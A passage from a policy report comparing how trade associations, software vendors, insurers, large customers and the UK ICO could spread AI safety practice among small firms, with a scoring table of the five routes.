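Insurance discounts are unlikely to change small firms' behaviour much. Suppose a letting agency pays £600 a year for insurance and gets 10% off for monitoring its chatbot. A manager who reads conversations for 40 minutes a week would spend about 35 hours a year to save £60. Making monitoring a condition of cover would have more effect, though the insurer might not check until the agency made a claim.

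An insurer that excludes AI from its coverage has even less influence, because it no longer needs to ask how a firm uses AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that exclusions also stop insurers from learning about the risk. Insurers also reach few small firms, since only about 10% of small American businesses have cyber insurance, according to Insurance Business' *Cowbell launches AI-native underwriting system*.

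Insurers also have little reason to prevent the many mistakes that cost too little for them to cover. Air Canada lost 812 Canadian dollars over false information from its chatbot, which is less than the excess on many business policies.

### Clauses from large customers

Contracts did more than endorsements to spread Cyber Essentials and the card-payment standard, and large customers could also use contracts to spread AI safety practice. A bank might require its bookkeeping contractor to keep the bank's records out of free chatbots, ask before using an AI agent and report errors within a day. The bookkeeper would probably comply, because losing the bank's business would hurt far more than losing membership of an association.

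There is less evidence that such clauses have reached small suppliers. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026) says customers increasingly expect terms on issues such as training data and ownership of AI output, but many existing supplier agreements lack them. Since 2024, British government guidance has offered public buyers sample questions about whether bidders used AI to write a tender or will use it to do the work.

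Customers mainly protect themselves. A bank that hires a bookkeeper has little reason to ask how the bookkeeper's software ranks job applicants, and no customer will ask a florist who sells to the public to sign an AI clause. Firms with many business customers can get too many questions. If 15 clients each send a bookkeeper a different two-hour questionnaire, answering them takes 30 hours without making the work safer.

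Customers can also demand insurance that a supplier no longer has. According to CSIS, businesses routinely refuse suppliers that cannot prove they have the relevant cover. In *What construction companies should know*, the insurance broker Gallagher advises construction firms to check whether their contracts assume general liability cover that an AI exclusion has removed. A small subcontractor that promised to be fully insured could unknowingly break its contract by using AI for one estimate.

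### The UK regulator's code

Since 12 May 2026, the ICO has had a legal duty to write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions that use personal data. Arnold & Porter explains that courts will have to take the finished code into account in relevant cases, and so will the ICO when it enforces the law. Fines under existing data protection law can reach £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

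Progress has been slow. In *Automated decision-making*, Burges Salmon, another law firm, expected the code in 2026, but by August Arnold & Porter didn't expect it to take effect until 2027. The best guide to the ICO's thinking is the draft guidance it consulted on from March to May.

The UK ICO's draft guidance covers decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone, such as rejecting a job applicant. Recent changes to the law relaxed the rules on these decisions. The ICO describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*).

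The rules apply to small firms that buy their tools as well as to large firms that build them. If a letting agency used software to reject applicants, the agency would be responsible for the decisions, whoever built the software. It would have to tell applicants about the automated decision, let them challenge it and give them a proper human review. To say that a person made the decision, the agency would need a member of staff to review each case before the decision took effect, rather than just click "approve" on whatever the software recommended.

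Many employers don't meet that test. The ICO's research on recruitment found that human review was often inconsistent or superficial, according to Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon*. Arnold & Porter adds that several employers didn't know or didn't acknowledge that their tools were making decisions alone.

The draft is less useful as advice for the owner of a small firm. Digital Policy Alert's *Information Commissioner's Office closes consultation on guidance on automated decision-making including profiling* lists its intended readers as data protection officers, compliance professionals and technical leads. Most small firms have none of these. The draft's length suggests that firms still have many requirements to meet, according to the law firm Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making*.

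More practical help may follow from the ICO, which has promised guidance on AI agents (ICO, 2026). *ICO updates AI plans for 2026/27* (Linkomies) reports that the ICO also plans guidance on using AI tools and services, and *ICO sets out plans for statutory AI code of practice* (Local Government Lawyer) mentions guidance on buying them. A letting agents' association could turn this guidance into two pages about tenant applications.

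### Five routes compared

The scores below are judgements on a scale from 1 (weak) to 5 (strong). A particular association or insurer could do better or worse than its group.

| Route | Reach | Knowledge of the trade | Power to enforce | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associations | 2: many of the smallest firms don't join, and few members act on a guide | 5: members do the work every day | 1: most can only expel, and rarely do | 3: depends on who funds them and drafts the text | 3: can revise a page in days, but often wait a year or more |
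| Vendors | 5: one update reaches every customer | 2: know the product better than the customer's work | 4: can block an action, but not careless use of an answer | 1: earn more when customers use more AI | 5: can change a setting within days |
| Insurers | 2: few small firms have cyber insurance, and some policies exclude AI | 3: know which claims a trade makes, but have few AI claims to study | 3: can refuse cover or a claim, but seldom inspect | 3: want fewer claims, but compete for customers | 3: usually change terms at renewal |
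| Large customers | 2: reach only their own suppliers | 3: understand the service they buy, but not the rest of the firm | 4: can end the contract, but often check only paperwork | 2: protect themselves before anyone else | 3: add clauses when they sign or renew a contract |
| Regulators | 4: bind every firm within the law's scope, though many owners never read the rules | 2: write for all trades at once | 4: can impose large fines, but investigate few small firms | 4: sell nothing, though ministers press them to support growth | 1: the ICO's code will take effect in 2027 at the earliest |

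The best route depends on the harm, so adding up each row would be misleading. Vendors are in the best position to limit what an agent can do, since the limit works even if the owner never thinks about it. They can do much less about a bookkeeper who believes a wrong answer. Associations know the most about the trade but have the least power to enforce their advice, so they would gain the most from a partner.

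### An association writes, somebody else requires

Vendors are probably the most promising partners for an association. A letting agents' association could ask the main property-software companies to supply AI agents that cannot access the deposit account and that need approval before they promise anyone a flat. It could recommend the products that comply, which would give vendors a commercial reason to agree. These defaults would also protect non-members who use the same software. But an association that depends on those vendors for sponsorship would find it hard to recommend a rival's product.

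An association could also write the AI questions on an insurer's application form. The wording would matter, because an owner could download a template just to answer yes to "Do you have an AI policy?" but would have to check the settings to answer "Can your agent send money without approval?" The insurer could ask for a screenshot of those settings. In return, the insurer could tell the association which mistakes lead to claims, information that no single small firm has.

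The association could agree with large customers on one questionnaire for the whole trade. A bookkeeper with 15 clients would then spend two hours on questionnaires instead of 30. Customers might accept a common form more readily if somebody checked a sample of the answers.

Like official approval, these arrangements make a bad guide more harmful, because an owner can't ignore advice that an insurer or customer insists on. If a software company had shaped the text, small firms might have to buy its product to stay insured. So small-firm members should have the final say on the text here too, and the insurer or customer should accept any product that meets it.

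Private partners are also least effective when the person harmed is an outsider. Cowbell's policy may cover claims of algorithmic discrimination, which gives the insurer some reason to ask about bias. But a rejected tenant who never learns that software made the decision won't sue, so the insurer has nothing to pay. For decisions like these, the regulator has to set the rule and check that firms follow it, and the association can explain what the rule means for a letting agent.
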